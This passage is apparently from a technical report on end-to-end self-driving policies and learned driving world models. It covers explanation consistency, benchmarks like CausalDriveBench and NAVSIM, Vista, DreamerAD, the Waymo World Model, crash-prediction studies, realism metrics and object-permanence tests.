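When NVIDIA rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good explanations, the share of explanations that matched the path fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for matching raised it to 85 per cent. But a match doesn't show that the explanation caused the path, because the model could have produced each separately from the same images.

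Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path followed the direction stated in its text. AutoVLA's did in 66 of 74 scenes (89%), and Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 (46%). This measure probably understates Alpamayo-1.5's consistency because it uses only the end of the path, and Alpamayo's explanations often describe a brief "nudge" round an obstacle, after which the car may return to its original line. AutoVLA's higher rate doesn't show that its text controls the path, since changing the text's meaning had little effect.

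In its last experiment, the team edited the images to remove an object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match them. These models clearly respond to what the cameras show, much more than VAD seemed to when its images were blank.

### Things that don't matter yet

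Anticipation also requires a policy to recognise when something harmless could soon become dangerous. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,285 questions about real scenes. An object counts as "dormant" if it does not affect the car now but could within half a second, such as a pedestrian standing beside a crossing. Thirteen models averaged 48.5 per cent on questions about dormant objects, while random guessing would score 45.8 per cent on the test as a whole.

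The best model, a general-purpose one, scored 70.6 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving policy built on a closely related language model, scored 36.9 per cent. The extra training for driving seems to have damaged its ability to answer such questions, although the test also counted answers in the wrong format as errors.

Chembu and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how well a model answered questions and how accurately it planned paths, so a model that answers badly may still drive well. The models also had trouble planning for imagined changes. UniDrive-VLA's paths were the most accurate in the original scenes, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but the error rose to 2.9 metres when it was asked to plan for a change such as a light turning red. This is weaker evidence of poor driving than it appears, because only the text described the change. The images still showed the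 original scene, whereas on the road the cameras would show the red light.

*Counterfactual VLA* proposes a more direct way to make a model anticipate. The model drafts a plan, reasons about what the plan might lead to, and revises it before acting. This would bring it closer to a model-based policy if the reasoning actually changes the path. Engineers can also add a learned prediction of future scenes to the policy.

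### How well the description fits

"Stimulus to response" is a fair description of ALVINN and DAVE-2. It fits the policies of 2025 and 2026 poorly when everything relevant is in view or was a moment ago, because these policies can use movement across several images, and training can build expectations about traffic into the network even if it does not output them explicitly.

For anything that disappeared more than about two seconds ago, however, the published versions in the table are almost as limited as a reactive policy. The child might still affect the car indirectly, because the car's recent speed is one of its inputs. If the car slowed while the child was visible, it may continue slowly. But the same tendency would keep a fast car going fast, and neither car would have a record of why it was travelling at that speed.

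This limit comes from the choice of inputs and isn't inherent to end-to-end driving. BeyondSight, the network that learned to keep hidden road users in its representation, is also trained end to end.

The software in cars that people can buy or hire is harder to judge. Companies rarely publish how many seconds of the past their networks receive, whether the networks keep track of hidden road users, or how they score on these benchmarks. One exception is comma.ai, which publishes how many seconds its network receives. NVIDIA trained and tested Alpamayo-R1 on its own recordings, about 80,000 hours from 25 countries, so outsiders can't fully repeat its results. But the company released the model, so Manalu and colleagues could rewrite its explanations and blank its cameras, which outsiders can't do with a network that its maker keeps private.

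## How are learned world models built, and what are they used for?

Driving world models are networks trained to predict what a car's cameras recorded next, whereas imitation learning trains a network to copy what a human driver did. Nobody has to label the recordings, because they already show what happened next. Developers use world models to train other networks, compare possible paths and generate artificial roads for testing. Many of the models are too slow to run in a moving car.

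### Training, step by step

Suppose engineers have a recording of someone driving past the parked van. Their training program does the following with it, and then with a very large number of other clips:

1. An encoder, a network that compresses images, turns each frame into a smaller set of numbers.
2. The world model receives the encoded past frames and the path the car took.
3. It predicts the encoded frames that come next.
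4. The program compares the prediction with the encoded version of the real next frames, and adjusts the world model to reduce the difference.

The difference is usually an average squared error, as in imitation learning.

A recording shows only what followed from what the driver did. If the driver kept going, the network has to learn the effects of braking from other clips in which a driver braked, so it has the least data for predicting the effects of actions that drivers rarely take.

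### Video, occupied space or an abstract state

Engineers have to choose the form in which the network predicts the future.

| Form of prediction | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Colour, texture, brake lights, gestures | Direct measurements of distance; whatever one object hides behind another |
| 3D occupancy | The position and shape of anything solid, even an object of unknown type | Signals, signs, gestures and most clues to intention |
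| Abstract internal state | Whatever training made useful | A form that people can inspect; often small details |

An occupancy model divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts which ones will be filled. This suits collision checks because the planner can test whether its path runs through a filled cube. But the grids are large. A space 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high, divided into 40-centimetre cubes, has 640,000 cubes for each time step.

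An abstract state is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, write the prediction as:

next state = f(current state, action)

A network that does not predict video never has to draw leaves or reflections, which saves a great deal of computation. Video preserves spatial detail and interactions between objects, according to Hou and colleagues, but the network has to keep the whole picture consistent and physically plausible. Lu and colleagues warn that a plausible future is not necessarily useful for control. WoTE, the research system that scores candidate paths, takes an intermediate approach by predicting a compressed map of the scene from above.

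Adding a predictive part to a policy isn't enough to produce a useful abstract state. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in which that part brought no improvement when it learned only through its effect on the final path. The network also needed training against what happened next.

None of these forms of model is guaranteed to represent the child behind the van. While the child stays hidden, a video model can predict every frame perfectly without keeping track of the child. Remembering the child improves its predictions in training only if the child reappears within the clip. An occupancy grid includes cubes behind the van, but training requires correct labels for them, and the car's sensors could not see that space.

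### Vista, a model that predicts video

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) built Vista, one of the better documented video models. They started with Stable Video Diffusion, a general-purpose network that turns a still image into a short video, and trained it further on about 1,735 hours of driving videos from YouTube. This training took about eight days on 128 data-centre graphics processors. The model has 2.5 billion parameters.

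Vista is a diffusion model. It is trained to remove random noise added to encoded future frames. To make a prediction, it starts with pure noise and removes the noise over 50 steps, guided by the present scene, to produce 25 frames at ten frames a second. Each frame is 1,024 by 576 pixels, with four times as many pixels as a frame from GAIA-1, a 2023 model from the British company Wayve.

Vista can start from one, two or three past frames. One frame shows where things are, two show how fast they are moving, and three show whether they are speeding up or slowing down. To predict further ahead, Vista takes the last three frames it predicted and generates another clip from them. Published examples continue for 15 seconds. Those three frames span only a fifth of a second. If a van hides a child in all three, Vista generates the next clip with no record of the child, even if an earlier clip showed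 the child walking behind the van.

A small figure also counts for little in the training error. A child 50 metres away might cover 200 of a frame's 590,000 pixels, or 0.03 per cent, so a network could leave the child out and still score very well. Gao and colleagues respond to the general problem with two extra terms:

total error = frame error + 1.0 × motion error + 0.1 × edge error

The motion term gives extra weight to places where the predicted movement differs from the recorded movement. The edge term penalises blurred outlines. In one example, a car ahead wrongly stayed still without the motion term but pulled away normally when the term was included. Gao and colleagues show these effects through selected examples, so it is hard to tell how often the extra terms help.

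YouTube videos don't come with steering data, so the team added nuScenes recordings, which include the car's movements, to teach Vista how actions change the scene. An engineer can control Vista's predictions with steering angles and speeds, a path, a destination point in the image, or a simple command such as "turn right".

The team checked whether the video followed the instructions by training another network to estimate the car's path from video and comparing its estimates with the real path. On nuScenes, the average difference was 1.82 when Vista received no action and 0.84 when it received the path. Some of the remaining difference came from the estimating network, which had an average difference of 0.38 even on real video. These results are good evidence that the simulated camera moves as instructed, but much weaker evidence about whether other road users react correctly.

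### Prediction as an extra training signal

A world model can improve a driving policy without running in the car. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveVLA-W0* that large vision-language-action models receive too little feedback when they learn only from recorded actions. A network that also has to predict a colour image of 256 by 144 pixels gets far more information about its mistakes, because the image contains about 110,000 numbers and a path with six points contains only twelve.

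They trained networks with and without image prediction on up to 70 million frames of driving, then tested them on 100 difficult scenarios. These are the results for a version that breaks images into discrete pieces and predicts them one by one:

| Frames used in training | Path error, learning from actions only | Path error, also predicting images |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 2.85 m | 2.75 m |
| 700,000 | 1.54 m | 1.60 m |
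| 70 million | 1.48 m | 1.06 m |

At the largest scale, image prediction cut the path error by 28.8 per cent, but from a weak starting point. A conventional network with 50 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the first model, had an error of only 1.26 metres without predicting images. A second version, built on a different language model, had an error of 1.11 metres, which image prediction reduced by only 3.7 per cent. Image prediction also cut that version's collision rate by 15.9 per cent, although it had raised the rate by 11 per cent in the test with 700,000 frames. Image prediction seems to help most when there is a lot of data, but how much it helps depends heavily on the network.

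Without earlier training on a larger collection of drives, the network scored 80.7 on the NAVSIM planning test. Training it first to predict images raised the score to 84.1, and including the car's actions in that training raised it to 85.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to predict images, without having to connect actions with their consequences.

On the road, DriveVLA-W0 normally skips image generation and outputs only a path. A smaller network dedicated to actions cut the time for each plan from 118 to 74 milliseconds.

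### EponaX on the streets of Shanghai

*EponaX* describes the same approach on a real vehicle. The Horizon Robotics team trained the model on about 35,000 hours of driving with 1,024 processors. Of its 3.1 billion parameters, 0.7 billion, including those that predict future scenes, are used only in training, not in the car.

The team also tested how far ahead those parts should predict. They trained three variants and drove each for one lap of a route about 20 kilometres long:

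| Prediction distance in training | Correct response to traffic lights | Driver interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 second | 76.2% | 23 |
| 1 to 10 seconds | 85.7% | 9 |
| 1 to 20 seconds | 95.2% | 5 |

Traffic differed from lap to lap, so the gap between nine and five interventions could easily be due to chance. The drop from 23 is harder to attribute to chance, and suggests that training a policy to predict distant events can change how it drives.

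In the main road test, safety drivers intervened 64 times over about 240 kilometres, or about 27 times per 100 kilometres. The published rate of three to five per 100 kilometres covers only the interventions the team classed as safety-related, such as those for wide turns, of which there were 12. Around 80 per cent of all interventions concerned traffic lights or navigation, and drivers had to step in at 24 of 570 traffic lights. Responding wrongly to a red light is arguably a safety problem too, so the published rate makes the system look more able to drive alone than it was.

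The road tests also revealed a fault that did not show up in the benchmark. When the policy received the car's current action as an input, its NAVSIM score rose slightly, from 90.2 to 90.7. On the road, however, interventions rose from 8 to 63 on a single lap, and the car moved off properly at only 13.3 per cent of opportunities, compared with 91.5 per cent without that input. The policy tended to continue whatever the car was already doing, which is the inertia problem of imitation learning. Predicting future scenes had not prevented this. The team removed the input, so the network had to infer the car's motion from successive images.

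### Comparing paths before choosing one

While driving, a car can also use a world model to compare several paths, as WoTE does. In DriveVLA-W0's tests, one design scored 85.3 on NAVSIM with a single path and 93.0 with the best of six, so choosing well can add almost eight points. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, found a similar gap in several other planners, which often proposed a better path than the one they selected.

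FastWorld compares possible paths with little computation. It proposes a set of paths, discards most of them after a quick check, and predicts one compact future state for each of the rest. It predicts this state, a short time ahead, directly rather than working through the steps in between. It then uses the prediction to adjust the path's existing score by a limited amount.

FastWorld scored 92.2 on NAVSIM, close to the human score. This result doesn't measure how much looking ahead helped, because the system also has its own ways of proposing and ranking paths. In the same comparison, the planner Drive-JEPA scored 93.7. Jia and colleagues group it with world-model methods because it learned its image features through prediction, but according to *MORE* (2026) it has no explicit model of future states. At least on this test, a planner can do very well without computing the future of each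 path.

Vista offers another way to score a path. The program makes five partial predictions from different random noise and measures how much they disagree. An unfamiliar action tends to produce more disagreement, which gives a lower score:

score = exp(−average disagreement between predictions)

Gao and colleagues tested this on 1,500 cases from Waymo recordings, which Vista was not trained on. The average score fell as they moved the path further from the human driver's. This method needs no labels or record of the correct path. But it measures how unusual an action is, and unusual actions are not always dangerous. It could give a low score to a hard swerve round a child, because few recordings contain one, and a high score to driving past the van at the usual speed.

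### Trial and error inside the model

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and on a real street some errors would cause crashes. *Dream to Control* (2019) describes Dreamer, an influential alternative that trains a policy on the compact states of a learned world model. Each practice run starts from a situation that really occurred and continues with predicted states and scores.

*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to driving. The team used Epona, an earlier relative of EponaX, which needed 100 noise-removal steps and about two seconds to predict each frame. Predicting four seconds of driving at two frames a second would therefore take about 16 seconds, far too long when training needs huge numbers of these predictions. The team trained the network so that one long step gave the same result as two steps half as long, then repeated this with longer and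 longer steps until a single step, taking 0.03 seconds, was enough.

For each scene, the program selects a group of paths and predicts the outcome of each. A scoring network rates each half-second of the predicted outcome for collisions, road edges, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. Training then makes the program more likely to select paths that score above the group's average. A predicted collision outweighs good progress because the safety scores multiply the others.

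On the second version of NAVSIM, the retrained policy scored 87.7 overall, up from 85.1 for the original. Its collision score rose from 97.1 to 98.0, closing almost a third of the gap to a perfect 100. Its progress score fell by 0.8 points, as the car became more cautious. In several examples, the original policy drove into stationary vehicles, while the retrained one stopped behind them.

These gains on the test are real, but the scoring network had learned from ratings produced by NAVSIM's own simulator, so the policy was trained with much the same scoring method that was later used to evaluate it. More detailed predictions did not change the final score, which was 87.7 with either 1 or 16 steps per frame.

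The world model becomes unreliable on paths that differ greatly from human driving, so Yang and colleagues limited the paths the policy could try. Each path has to end within 10 metres of the recorded driver's end point in the direction of travel, within 5 metres to the side, and within 20 degrees of the driver's final heading. This is a serious restriction in the example of the hidden child. A driver who passes the van at 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in four seconds. An emergency stop would take about 12 metres and end 28 metres short of that point, which is outside the 10-metre limit, so the policy could not practise it in that scene.

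### The Waymo World Model

Developers can also use generated worlds to test self-driving systems. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo argues for starting with Genie 3 because a model trained only on its own fleet's recordings would be limited to what the fleet had encountered. Waymo's demonstrations include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

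Waymo's driving software relies on lidar as well as cameras, so video alone would not be enough to test it. The company trained the model further to turn what it had learned from flat video into matching lidar data. The two outputs have to agree because if a simulated child appeared in the camera images but returned no laser points, the test would show how the software handles a faulty sensor rather than how it responds to a child.

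Engineers can control the scene in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions when replaying a real event, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can edit the scene layout by changing the road, setting the traffic lights and placing other road users. They can also write instructions to change the weather or the time of day, or to create a whole scene.

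Older simulators often rebuild a recorded street as a 3D scene. Waymo points out that these reconstructions break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the street from there. A generative model can fill in the missing views, but these are plausible inventions, so a tester needs to know whether they are accurate enough for the test. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with camera and lidar data, which ties the scene more closely to a real drive.

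Long simulations are difficult because they need more computation and the picture tends to become less stable. Waymo has a more efficient variant of its model for longer situations, such as two cars negotiating a narrow street. The company says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, compared with nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads by the time of the announcement.

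Waymo says the model is meant to prepare its driving software for rare situations before the software meets them on the road, and to set a more demanding safety test. Waymo presents the model as a simulator and doesn't describe the cars as running it to decide what to do. The announcement consists of demonstrations and gives no figures for how closely the simulated sensor data match real data or how much the model improved the driving, so its benefit is harder to judge than the benchmark gains of DreamerAD or DriveVLA-W0.

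### How long a prediction takes

A car at 36 km/h travels a metre every tenth of a second. The following times come from different processors, some of them built for data centres, so they give only a rough comparison:

| System | What it computes | Processor | Time | Distance travelled at 36 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWorld | Compact futures for a few paths | RTX 4090 | 8 ms | 0.1 m |
| WoTE | Futures seen from above | RTX 4090 | 20 ms | 0.2 m |
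| DriveVLA-W0 | A path only | H200 | 74 ms | 0.7 m |
| *MORE* | A compact future and a path | RTX 4090 | 110 ms | 1.1 m |
| SV-WAM | Encoded future video and a path | H20 | 848 ms | 8.5 m |
| SV-WAM | The same, with viewable video | H20 | 2,242 ms | 22.4 m |

*SV-WAM* (2026) describes a model that covers all directions around the car. The deployed version doesn't generate future video, which lets it produce about two plans a second on an H800 processor. EponaX produces ten a second, using two copies of the network on two RTX 5090 cards.

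The cost of comparing paths can rise steeply. For WoTE, *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* gives it as roughly proportional to:

number of paths × number of time steps × (number of map cells)²

The work grows with the square of the number of cells because the network relates every cell to every other cell. A square area 64 metres wide contains 64 cells if each is 8 metres wide. With cells 1 metre wide, it contains 4,096, and the calculation takes about 4,000 times as much work. These systems are fast largely because their cells are coarse, but a child takes up very little of an 8-metre cell.

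A car doesn't have to wait for a slow prediction before it brakes. A faster program can brake for anything that appears, while the slower model helps with decisions that the car can make several seconds ahead, such as slowing down before it reaches a row of parked vans. Waiting for the prediction would use up much of the room for braking. In the earlier example, a car at 10 metres per second with a 0.5-second response needed 12.1 metres to stop. With an 848-millisecond response, it would need 15.6 metres.

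Models can also run more slowly on a vehicle's computer than in the laboratory. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of five driving models on such a computer, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. Even with nothing else running on the graphics processor, three of the five were more than 10 per cent slower than in the laboratory on the same type of processor. In the conditions of actual use, Alpamayo-1.5 and WAM-Flow missed the deadline, WAM-Flow by 7 milliseconds. Two more missed it when the team counted the whole delay and not just the network's computing time. Only DriveVLA-W0 still met the deadline, and it normally skips predicting future images when it drives.

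## Do driving world models predict danger correctly?

A driving world model can help a car choose a path only if it predicts a collision when a path leads to one. Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few collisions. Drivers brake or swerve when a situation becomes dangerous, so even risky moments nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested whether models trained on such recordings wrongly predict that dangerous situations will end safely. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from only the cases that came through safely.

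### Half a second before a crash

The researchers took 100 dashcam videos in which the car with the camera crashed. They gave each world model one frame from shortly before each impact and the car's actual path, and the model generated 25 frames of what would follow. People who weren't told which model had made each video then recorded whether it showed a collision.

The models started half a second before impact. Vista, the video model described earlier, produced a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes. GEM, a later driving model of the same kind, did so in 12 scenes, and the researchers' own model, which had also learned from accident videos, did so in 86. At 36 km/h, a car travels 5 metres in half a second but needs 12.1 metres to stop in the earlier example, so it would be too late to brake for something directly ahead.

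Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by making the car leave the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing or stopping. In other videos the gap never closed, because the other vehicle moved in step with the car or the whole scene froze. These outcomes covered nearly two-thirds of each model's scenes. In roughly another quarter, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded from view. In one real crash, a van crossed in front of the car. The van vanished in Vista's video, and the car stopped in GEM's.

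Such errors are particularly harmful when a planner uses the model to compare paths, such as driving on and braking. If the model wrongly predicts that driving on ends in a gentle stop, both paths look safe, and the planner will choose the one that appears to make more progress.

The new model starts from the same general-purpose video network as Vista. The team trained it on about 15,600 short clips, roughly half of them ordinary driving from nuScenes and half from a collection of accident videos. The accident half included 6,194 crashes. Training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that other road users occupy:

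training error = Σ (1 + extra weight for road users) × (prediction error)²

Without the extra weight, a distant child hardly affects the total.

The gap between 9 and 86 is far too large to be chance, but the accident videos may not explain all of it, because the models also differ in other ways. The test scenes came from the same collection as the crash videos used to train the new model, although not from the same videos, so the new model had learned from this kind of footage while Vista and GEM had not. The test also gave Vista only one frame, although it can use up to three to judge motion, so the result may understate Vista's ability.

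### Is the new model too pessimistic?

Accident videos also have a selection problem, because they all end in a crash. A model trained on them could learn to predict a collision whenever it receives dashcam footage. To check, the researchers tested the models on 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection. The new model predicted a collision in four clips (8 per cent), and Vista and GEM did so in one each (2 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model predicted a collision in more than one. The new model evidently responds to what is happening in the scene as well as to the look of the footage.

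However, the uneventful clips came from before anything unusual had begun, so they don't show what the model would predict for a near miss, such as a cyclist who wobbles towards the car and recovers. A model that had only learned to predict a crash whenever something is close ahead could do well on both sets of clips. Ruling that out would require testing the model on scenes that look equally dangerous, some of which ended safely.

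Even a low rate of false alarms matters when real crashes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is about to end in a crash. A million scenes would then include 100 crashes, and a model that catches 86 per cent of them would predict 86. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would also give about 10,000 false warnings, more than 100 for each correct one, so a car that braked hard at every warning would be unusable.

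The study also generated only one video per scene, although these models start from random noise and can produce different futures from the same frame. One video per scene can't show whether Vista would produce a crash in nine out of every 100 videos of each scene, or in every video of nine scenes and none of the other 91. In the first case, a planner that generated enough videos would have good reason to brake, since a 9 per cent chance of a collision is far above any sensible threshold. In the second, the planner would get no warning in those 91 scenes, however many videos it generated.

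A better test would generate many futures for each scene and treat the share containing a crash as a probability. The Brier score, long used to judge weather forecasts, measures the error of such probabilities:

error = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

Here the outcome is 1 if the scene ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't, and a perfect score is 0. A model that predicted a 9 per cent chance of a crash would score 0.83 if the scene ended in one, and a model that predicted an 80 per cent chance would score 0.64 if it didn't. The measure therefore penalises both underestimating and overestimating the risk, provided the test includes scenes with and without crashes.

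### Choosing between two paths

The Wisconsin team next tested whether better predictions led to better choices. They selected 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 out of 1 and the other below 0.2. A world model generated a video for each path, and a program scored both videos for safety, progress and comfort, then chose the path with the higher score.

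The chosen paths averaged 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the new model. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. Because the bad paths scored between 0 and 0.2, choosing at random would have averaged between 0.48 and 0.58. Vista was therefore only a little better than chance, while the new model picked the better path in about four out of five cases. The choices were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how much the model would improve ordinary driving.

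The team also recorded six trials in which they pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a research van. A person drove the van, and the world models only chose whether to continue or brake at ten moments from each trial. The researchers counted the driver's action as correct.

| Moment | Correct action | Vista correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy moved | Continue | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
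| As it entered the van's path | Brake | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

All three of the new model's mistakes were decisions to brake just before the dummy began to cross. Once braking was necessary, Vista chose correctly less than half the time. In one example, the program gave Vista's predictions a score of 0.75 for continuing and 0.59 for braking, and gave the new model's predictions 0.06 for continuing and 0.98 for braking. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of how predictive models can help other AI systems, warns that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none, which fits Vista's choices here.

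The trials are encouraging because neither model had learned from this van's camera. But there were only six, and ten moments from the same crossing are not independent tests. The dummy came from behind a parked vehicle in three of them, but it had already begun to enter the van's path when braking was needed, so the trials don't test whether the model slows for somebody who is still hidden. The van was approaching at only 2 to 4 metres per second. With the reaction time and brakes used in earlier examples, it would need between 1.3 and 3.1 metres to stop, so an ordinary emergency braking system might have done just as well.

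The new model uses one front camera, so it can't predict anything approaching from outside that view. It also takes about 23 seconds to generate one video on a workstation processor, and a car travelling at 36 km/h covers 230 metres in that time.

*SAFER* (2026) describes a much faster model that also learns from failures. It trains on simulated drives that continue after the driving software makes mistakes, until the consequences are clear. An expert then rates each situation and gives the action to take. The model predicts compact states instead of generating video, and a separate part estimates the risk of a collision. On recorded drives, this part predicted collisions before they happened and raised no false alarms. The planner runs in real time on a single graphics processor.

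*SAFER* also analyses a problem that affects any planner searching for the best predicted result. Suppose ten paths are equally good, but the model's score for each contains a random error. The planner will choose the path whose error raises its score the most. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chosen path's score will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The errors tend to be larger for actions that are rare in the training data. Trying those actions would correct the model, but some attempts would end in crashes, which is a strong reason to collect them in simulation.

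### Why realistic video is weak evidence

By three standard measures, the new Wisconsin model's videos of ordinary driving were about as realistic as Vista's and GEM's, or more so. These measures gave little indication of how differently the models would predict crashes.

One of them, Fréchet video distance, shows why. A program converts every video into a list of numbers that describe its appearance and movement. It then compares a whole set of generated videos with a set of real ones. If there were only one number per video, the formula would be:

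distance = (real average − generated average)² + (real spread − generated spread)²

A lower distance means that the two sets are more alike. Suppose a pedestrian wrongly vanishes in one generated video out of 100, changing that video's number by 1. The average moves by only 0.01, which adds about 0.0001 to the distance. The distance also doesn't measure whether each video has the right ending. A model could predict a crash on a safe street and a safe drive before a real crash. Swapping the two endings would correct both predictions, but the distance wouldn't change as long as the generated set as a whole stayed the same. If none of the real videos contains a crash, a model isn't penalized for never producing one.

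*DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined this distance with measures of movement, consistency and whether road users disappear without reason. It tested 14 models on 400 scenes from around the world, half of them from internet videos. For the internet scenes, 94 per cent of videos from Kling, a commercial video generator, had no road users vanishing unnaturally, compared with 82 per cent for Vista and 78 per cent for GEM.

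No single measure in *DrivingGen* is reliable by itself. The driving model VaViM scored highest on the disappearance test, at 98 per cent, but its videos were the least like real ones and their motion was the least steady. The disappearance test also depends on another AI model's judgement. It accepts a road user going out of sight behind something as natural, but doesn't check whether the generator keeps track of that road user afterwards.

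Motion can look smooth and still be impossible. The grip between tyres and road limits how hard a car can brake:

stopping distance after the brakes engage = speed² ÷ (2 × grip × 9.8)

At 10 metres per second, a car needs about 7 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 26 metres on an icy road with a coefficient of 0.2. A video of a car stopping in 7 metres on ice might not look strange to most people, but a planner that relied on it would brake far too late.

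Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *VehDyn*, tested this by comparing the motion in generated videos with exact records from a vehicle simulator. They varied the vehicle, speed, manoeuvre and road grip separately. For obeying the limits of grip and responding correctly to changed conditions, no model reached 92 per cent of the score of the simulator's own videos. Visual quality was only weakly related to correct motion, as the rankings of six of the 12 models illustrate:

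| Model | Type | Rank for visual quality | Rank for vehicle motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video 2.5 | General | 1 | 3 |
| SkyReels-V2 | General | 2 | 7 |
| Wan 2.2 | General | 3 | 9 |
| DrivingWorld | Driving | 9 | 1 |
| GEM | Driving | 11 | 4 |
| Vista | Driving | 12 | 8 |

The comparison in the table favours the driving models, because they received the vehicle's path as an input, while the general models received only a written description of the movement. A path that ends after a long skid already contains much of the effect of ice. But even with the path, Epona, the relative of EponaX used in DreamerAD, stayed within the limits of grip in only 39 per cent of the frames that tested this. The simulator's own videos scored only 90 per cent, because estimating motion from video introduces errors. The test also involved only one vehicle, with no other traffic.

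Realism and physics tests both miss some of the errors found in the Wisconsin study. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks generated videos against five physical laws, including that objects don't pass through each other or move without a force. A van that vanishes would violate the conservation of mass, but a car ahead that speeds up just in time to avoid a collision violates none of the five laws. Only a comparison with the real outcome would reveal that error.

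### Physical laws or familiar cases

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues asked whether video models learn physical laws or copy the nearest training example. Copying would explain the safe endings that Vista and GEM produced, because the closest matches for a dangerous scene in their training data were probably scenes in which somebody braked in time.

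Video models have improved a great deal since 2024. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity, momentum and changes of shape. But Zidan and colleagues (2026) concluded that current models still capture patterns that usually accompany physical behaviour and do not enforce physical laws. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also notes that a model that shows an apple falling may be following the text prompt, not the physics of the scene.

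One way to separate these explanations is to change a single detail in the instructions without stating the result. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with 319 pairs of instructions for real images of driving and robot arms. For example, a model had to make one video of a car crawling forward and another of the same car accelerating as hard as it could. Another AI model judged whether the two videos differed as physics predicts.

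Grok Imagine, the best of nine general-purpose video models, passed 51.7 per cent of the paired checks, while the four open models averaged 27.8 per cent. One of the open models, HunyuanVideo 1.5, passed the physics check for 64.4 per cent of individual videos but only 12.2 per cent of pairs. Models did best when the change had an obvious visual effect. They produced the right difference in outcome in 40.4 per cent of pairs about how hard or how far something moves, but in only 14.2 per cent of pairs about how slippery a surface is.

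Much of the gap between individual and paired scores comes from videos that were already faulty. Of the 314 pairs in which both videos passed every individual check, only 13.1 per cent failed the paired physics check. These failures are still a serious problem for a planner, because neither video alone would reveal the error. The judge agreed with people 82 per cent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other.

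*What-If World* controls the models through text, whereas a planner would give a driving model a path. The same method would work for paths. A tester could request videos of light and hard braking from the same starting frame, measure the stopping distance in each, and compare the difference with a real car's.

### When an object goes out of sight

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, keeps track of an object after it is hidden. V-JEPA 2 fills in missing parts of a video as abstract states rather than pictures. The researchers showed it a moving ball, hid the strip the ball was travelling along, and had the model predict what was in the strip. They compared each prediction with the model's own encoding of two complete videos, one in which the ball kept moving and one in which it disappeared.

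Immediately after the ball was hidden, one version of the model gave a prediction closer to the video with the ball in 92 per cent of scenes. About 0.3 seconds later, the figure was zero. For a larger version, the figure fell from 98 to 17 per cent. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the first version's predictions were closer to the video with the ball in 41 per cent of scenes on average, but copying the last view would have scored at least 97 per cent. By comparison, the cyclist in the earlier example takes more than two seconds to pass behind a bus.

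The model's predictions still contained a weak trace of the ball. The result also depended on how much of the surrounding picture was visible. When the researchers hid most of it, as in the model's original training, one version kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds. They suggest that when the surroundings are visible, the model may fill the gap using them rather than what it saw earlier.

Xie and Alanwar trained a model on artificial scenes of a ball in a closed box. After just 3,000 training steps, the share of scenes in which it predicted that the ball was still inside had risen from 5 to 100 per cent, and its score on a standard test of intuitive physics had risen from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. But training without any boxes also raised the test score, so the test couldn't show whether a model had learned that objects in a closed box are still there.

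Another kind of training, on real video, taught the model that a hidden object stays where it was last seen. If it treated a cyclist behind a bus the same way, it would predict that the cyclist had stopped. A simple tracker assumes instead that the cyclist keeps riding at the same speed. A car can't safely rely on either prediction alone.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, trained a video generator on 1.5 million artificial clips of objects that go behind screens, into containers or up against barriers. In a blind comparison of 14 models, 20 people ranked it first among the four that continue an existing video. Two commercial generators of another type ranked slightly higher, and the ratings imply that people would prefer the trained model's video to one of theirs about 44 per cent of the time. That is a good result for a model with much lower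 picture resolution, but people's preferences don't show how often the videos were physically correct.

Neither experiment used street scenes. To adapt Xie and Alanwar's method, a tester could create a video of a child walking behind a van, then make two otherwise identical versions, one with the child still behind the van and one without. Four seconds later, the tester would check which version the model's prediction resembled more. Vista would probably fail, because its three-frame memory is far too short.

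## Which road failures involved something the car could not see or had lost sight of?

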